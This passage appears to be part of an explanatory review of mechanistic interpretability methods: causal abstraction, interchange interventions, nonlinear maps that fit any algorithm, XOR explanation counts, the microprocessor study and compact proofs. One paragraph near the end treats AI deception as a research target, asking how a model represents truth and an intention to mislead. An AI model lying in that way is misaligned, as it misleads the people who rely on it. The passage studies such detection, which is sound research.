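Researchers should therefore test any claim about the shape of a trajectory against random paths with the same number of points, step size and covariance, and smoothness. Under the same analysis, the real path must have a feature that the random paths lack, and that feature must appear again on new texts. If the claim is about meaning, researchers should also shuffle the words or labels, as Hosseini and colleagues and Shai and colleagues did. If it is about correct answers, they should compare right and wrong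 responses of similar length to the same question.

This doubt applies less to Llama's path from 300 to 700 than to most others, because the model's output probabilities, which don't depend on principal components, show the same shift in mean and temporary rise in spread.

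## What a description at one level implies at another

A random walk can trace the same orderly curve as a network that is computing something, so the curve alone can't show that the network is computing. Each inference from one level to another needs its own justification, whether researchers measure activations and draw conclusions about algorithms or remove a weight and draw conclusions about behaviour. Causal abstraction is the most developed account of what would justify these inferences.

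### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one of these rules, usually with a fixed value. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are activations, and we can write a simple algorithm as a causal model too.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, relate a detailed model L to a simple model H by two translations. One, τ, turns states of L into states of H. The other, ω, turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

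τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

An analyst can therefore change the network and translate the result, or translate the change and run the simple model, and get the same answer.

One example is a task with two shapes and two faces, where the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple model of this task has one variable for whether the shapes match, another for whether the faces match, and an output that compares the two. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with hand-set weights in which two neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) from the numbers that encode the shapes. These neurons have equal values only if the shapes match, so the model's shape variable corresponds to a relation between the two neurons, not to either one alone.

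Trained networks rarely match a simple model this neatly. In a network trained on the same task, no grouping of neurons matched the simple model, but researchers found a match after rotating a layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a change of coordinates before the comparison. The main difficulty is deciding how much change to allow.

The usual test is the interchange intervention. A researcher patches activations from a second input into the network and makes the matching swap in the simple model. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output.

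For the seven-day model, the simple model can have one internal variable, the input day, and output that day plus two. If the original input is Monday and we replace its activation with Friday's, the seven-day model outputs Sunday, which is Friday plus two, as the simple model predicts. The prediction holds for all 49 pairs of original and replacement days.

The perfect score is weak evidence because the model's output depends only on this activation. Replacing it has the same effect as asking about Friday, and a list of seven questions and answers would also pass the test. The test becomes informative when it replaces only part of the activation.

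For example, suppose an analyst wrongly claims that the first coordinate alone represents the day. Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Friday's gives (−0.9010, 0), which lies halfway between Thursday and Friday, so the model's answer is a tie between Saturday and Sunday. Over all 49 combinations, the output agrees with the claim in 21, or 43%, if ties count as wrong, compared with 14% for guessing. A false claim can therefore score three times as well as chance, so researchers should compare a claim's accuracy with that of rival hypotheses as well as with guessing.

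### From geometry to computation

When two networks arrange their activations alike, it is tempting to conclude that they compute alike. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly when this follows for networks with two matrices and no nonlinear function:

h = W₁x, output = W₂h

If we change coordinates in W₁ and undo the change in W₂, the hidden activations h change but the output stays the same, as with the stretched seven-day model. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that don't affect the output. Together, these two freedoms allow almost any arrangement of the hidden activations. In a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the best possible answers.

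In a similar experiment on a trained ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits, an optimiser reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images until they formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image.

Networks can also have the same geometry but compute different functions. The seven days of the week form the same circle whether the next matrix adds two days or three, so the circle of inputs doesn't show how far the model rotates it.

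This complicates studies that compare networks with each other or with brains. One common method uses linear regression to predict one system's activations from another's. When Braun and colleagues applied it to networks with known functions, the result depended mainly on how much freedom each network's hidden layer had, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

Some solutions do have a geometry that reflects the task. Consider a network with one hidden unit that has to turn the number 1 into 1, so the product of its weights must be 1. The weights (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both work. Noise in the input affects them equally, because it passes through the same product. If independent errors with variance σ² affect the weights instead, the expected squared error is

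σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

The first term is 2σ² for (1, 1) and 16.06σ² for (4, ¼). Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, in the linear networks that best withstand noise in their weights, the training data fully determine the similarities between hidden activations. Neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data has this effect.

The elephant-shaped geometries show what is possible, but training may produce something very different. The digit network's geometry reflected the digits before the researchers reshaped it, and Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may favour solutions of that kind. Large language models also tolerate 4-bit rounding, which adds noise to the weights, so their geometry is probably less arbitrary than an elephant shape. But the theorem covers only the best possible linear networks, and tolerating some noise is a weaker property than the theorem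 requires.

Ordinary training can distort geometry too. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of each input. Although the features played matching roles in the task and the networks learned them equally well, those that were simpler to compute or learned earlier tended to account for more of the variation in the activations.

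A feature's size in activation space is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a network stores an easy feature as ±3 along one direction and a hard one as ±1 along a perpendicular direction. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance, but the next matrix can recover both perfectly. An analyst who kept only the first principal component would lose the hard feature.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen and colleagues, 2025) discusses homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. This technique lets a program compute on encrypted numbers, so the computation is orderly but the intermediate results look random to anyone without the key. The example shows only that no general rule lets us infer the computation from the visible structure of activations. Interventions such as manifold steering are better evidence because they test how the rest of the model uses the shape.

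### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Interventions also have a weakness, which comes from the change of coordinates. To look for variables that don't line up with neurons, researchers apply a reversible function φ to a layer's activations, swap part of the transformed vector, reverse φ and run the rest of the network. They train φ so that the network's outputs match the simple model's as often as possible. Most studies restrict φ to rotations and similar linear maps.

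*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction. It proves, under fairly weak assumptions, that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. The result covers swaps between activations that real inputs produce, the version of causal abstraction that researchers use in practice.

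The seven-day model shows how such a match can arise. An algorithm could store the length and first letter of a day's English name and use them to look up the answer. Saturday is (8, S) and Sunday is (6, S). If we copy the length from Sunday to Saturday, the algorithm has (6, S), so it answers Tuesday, the answer for Sunday.

The seven-day model contains no information about spelling, but φ can supply all of it. φ can send each day's point to the number of letters in the day's name and the alphabet position of its first letter, so Saturday goes to (8, 19) and Sunday to (6, 19). If we replace Saturday's 8 with Sunday's 6 and reverse φ, we get Sunday's point, and the model answers Tuesday. A φ that places all seven days this way, and matches each leftover combination with some point that gives the required answer, will pass every test.

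Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program can learn such functions. In a small network trained on a version of the matching task, they used rotations to find the simple model's variables in the first two layers but did much worse in the third. A nonlinear φ was nearly perfect in all three, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of φ. The nonlinear φ also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

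They then tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, the text ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the names recur. With a sufficiently complex φ, the algorithm matched the largest model almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. The model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, so φ must have supplied the missing ability.

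The same problem came up in an older debate about probes. A flexible enough classifier can learn a task by itself, whatever the activations represent. Davies and Khakzar give the example of a language model trained to write captions from the output of a fixed image network. The language model is technically a probe of the image network, but much of the captioning ability comes from the language model.

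### Restricted maps and new inputs

One reply is to keep φ simple. In the mango task, the accuracy of linear maps rose over training roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, as it should if the match is real. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason but say they can't justify the preference formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

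Linearity doesn't rule out false matches either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are more restrictive than these maps, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

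Another reply is to test φ on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. Such tests are central to Geiger and colleagues' answer. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even under a contrived φ, because an analyst can still use φ to control the network's outputs. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in cases nobody has examined. For example, if a model seems to check whether a price lies between two numbers, the same account should still work when the price is in Turkish lira.

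Geiger and colleagues also remark that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to learn the nonlinear maps. That describes one result, in which accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that just copies the first item. Most of the other matches were easy to learn, so we can't rely on training being difficult when a match is false.

Testing on new inputs is the better safeguard, because a researcher can do it without first deciding how models store information. But if a match fails on new names, the failure alone doesn't show whether φ memorised the old ones or the model handles familiar and unfamiliar names differently.

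### How many explanations can be perfect?

Sutter and colleagues show that a very flexible search finds too many matches. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, also found too many, but without flexible maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The network is small enough for a program to list nearly every candidate explanation.

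They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network with everything else removed, and 85 of these parts gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that matched its variables. They tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that would fit in the network. Interchange interventions gave a perfect score to 159 different ways of matching variables to neurons, including some for both formulas.

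No network had exactly one circuit reading, and larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

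The circuit counts depend on a lenient test, which removes everything outside a circuit at once. In Bushnaq and colleagues' bracket example, 14 subcomponents were enough to pass this test, but 158 were needed when the removal was adversarial. Many of the 85 circuits would probably fail a stricter test. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But the 159 placements passed the interchange test, which is among the strictest in common use, and larger tasks have many more candidates to eliminate.

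Exact agreement doesn't determine where a variable is located, either. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all matching interventions even if each variable doesn't have its own place in the network. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, assigns every variable a separate group of neurons or transformed coordinates. The XOR network shows that several assignments can satisfy even this definition.

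Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only needs predictions can use either. The choice between "add two" and "subtract five" in the seven-day model is equally harmless. The choice between the XOR explanations matters more, because they name different neurons. An engineer who wants to change one step of the computation has to know which neurons to edit, and explanations that make the same predictions about the unedited network may make different ones about the edited network.

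### The microprocessor study

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether such ambiguities would disappear with enough data. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and the simulation let them record every one while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers already know how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could compare their findings with the right answer.

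"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied methods from neuroscience to a simulated chip running three video games. One experiment disabled transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists study injuries to the brain. Some transistors were essential to all three games, some to none, and some to only one. A transistor essential only to Donkey Kong could be called a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it performs a simple operation that the game happens to need. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in producing it. Methods for reducing the data to a few dimensions recovered some real signals, such as the chip's clock. But the analyses did not reveal how the chip organises its work, with registers that hold numbers and circuits that add them.

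We can make the same kind of mistake with the seven-day model. If we set the upper-right entry of its matrix to zero, the model gives wrong answers for Tuesday, Wednesday and Sunday and right answers for the other four days. The entry is part of a rotation that applies to every day, not a weight for just those three. The other four answers stay right because their outputs are still close enough to their targets.

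The simulation in the microprocessor study was a low-level description, and it predicted the chip's behaviour perfectly, so the study is not an argument against low-level description. The methods that failed belonged to several levels. Disabling transistors resembles zeroing weights, relating their activity to brightness resembles probing, and reducing the data to a few dimensions resembles much of the work on activation geometry. In each case, a correct measurement led to a wrong or empty interpretation because nobody had a specific hypothesis about the computation that the measurement could refute.

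The comparison with language models has limits. People designed the chip in separate modules, whereas training shapes all parts of a language model together. The study also used only three games, a very narrow range of behaviour, while researchers can give a language model millions of different prompts. Geiger and colleagues cite the study among arguments that unlimited access to a brain would still leave most of the work of explaining it to be done. Researchers already have this kind of access to open-weight models, and the many competing accounts in the previous sections support the point.

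### Compact proofs

A mathematical proof gives the firmest link between levels, because it derives a fact about behaviour from the weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such proofs to measure how good an explanation is. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

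The simplest proof of a model's accuracy runs the model on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it soon becomes too long as the number of possible inputs grows. Lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. An analyst who understands the model can treat many inputs together. For example, if an attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it, the proof can check how much more the head attends to larger numbers and how reliably it copies, without running every list.

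Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and the guarantees were tighter when that understanding was more faithful to the model. Proofs therefore objectively penalize an explanation that leaves out something important, because they have to allow for whatever it omits.

These allowances are also the main obstacle. The seven-day model with its matrix rounded to one decimal shows why. Suppose we want to prove that it still answers correctly after n applications without a pick in between. A proof that ignores the form of the rounding error can use only its size. Each application moves a point of length one by 0.0337, and the errors can add up to

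1.0337ⁿ − 1

The answer is guaranteed to be right while the total error is below 0.434, half the distance between neighbouring days, so this proof covers 10 applications. Another short proof uses the geometry to treat the error as a small shortfall in the angle of each rotation, and it covers all 16 applications that the model gets right.

In a transformer, the weights usually differ from the analyst's account in ways that have no recognised structure, so a proof must assume the worst-case error at every step, and these errors compound. Gross and colleagues call them "compounding structureless errors" and identify them as a key challenge for the approach.

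MLPs are another obstacle, because a proof has to account for their nonlinear functions. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made progress on this for small transformers that add numbers on a circle, as the seven-day model does. They found that the MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. This let them aim for a useful limit on the MLP's error using computation proportional to its number of weights. The geometric account made the weights easier to check, but the models were tiny and their task could be fully specified, unlike ordinary conversation.

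### The case for combining levels

Because of these gaps between levels, cognitive scientists and interpretability researchers have argued for working at several levels at once. Zhonghao He and colleagues use Marr's levels and maintain that each adds something the others lack. A complete map of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain its behaviour, and nobody could discover the rules that keep a flock together by studying a single bird.

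Findings at one level limit which descriptions can be correct at another. Knowing what problem a model must solve narrows the set of algorithms worth considering, and knowing its parts rules out algorithms that those parts could not run. If descriptions at different levels conflict, at least one needs more work.

To study deception, for example, a researcher first has to define what would count as lying for an AI system and when the system does it. The researcher can then ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to mislead, how it combines them, and which layers or attention heads carry this out. A direction that a probe labels "deception" is hard to interpret without the definition, because it might only track fiction or sarcasm.

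Ku and colleagues add that an ideal solution is useful even when a model doesn't follow it, because departures from the ideal show what the lower levels must explain. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to one, but GPT-4's estimates deviate systematically from such rules. The training objective alone doesn't reveal what mechanism produces these deviations. Davies and Khakzar treat explanations of behaviour and of internal mechanisms as complementary, and distinguish studying what a model represents from studying what it does with those representations.

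The best support for this view comes from studies that had to use more than one level of description. For example, Gurnee and colleagues needed both activations and weights to explain line breaks.

The objection is that pluralism gives no rule for choosing between accounts. Méloux and colleagues accept that different explanations can coexist when they answer different questions, but their XOR explanations all answer the same question, by the same standard, and still conflict. Adding a level of description helps only if it gives a reason to prefer one of them. A description of the problem doesn't, since every candidate computes XOR, and neither does the list of weights, since every candidate fits the same network. Méloux and colleagues also considered preferring the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one candidate.

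Geiger and colleagues would choose a description according to what the explanation is for, so the choice depends on the purpose of the person asking rather than on the model. This is reasonable when the purpose is clear enough to imply a test, such as predicting answers about an unfamiliar currency, but "understanding the model" is too vague. Constraints between levels can also mislead if the evidence isn't independent. A circuit, a probe and a steering experiment that all use the same hundred prompts may agree because of a quirk in those prompts, so researchers who combine levels should test each account on inputs that weren't used to find the others.
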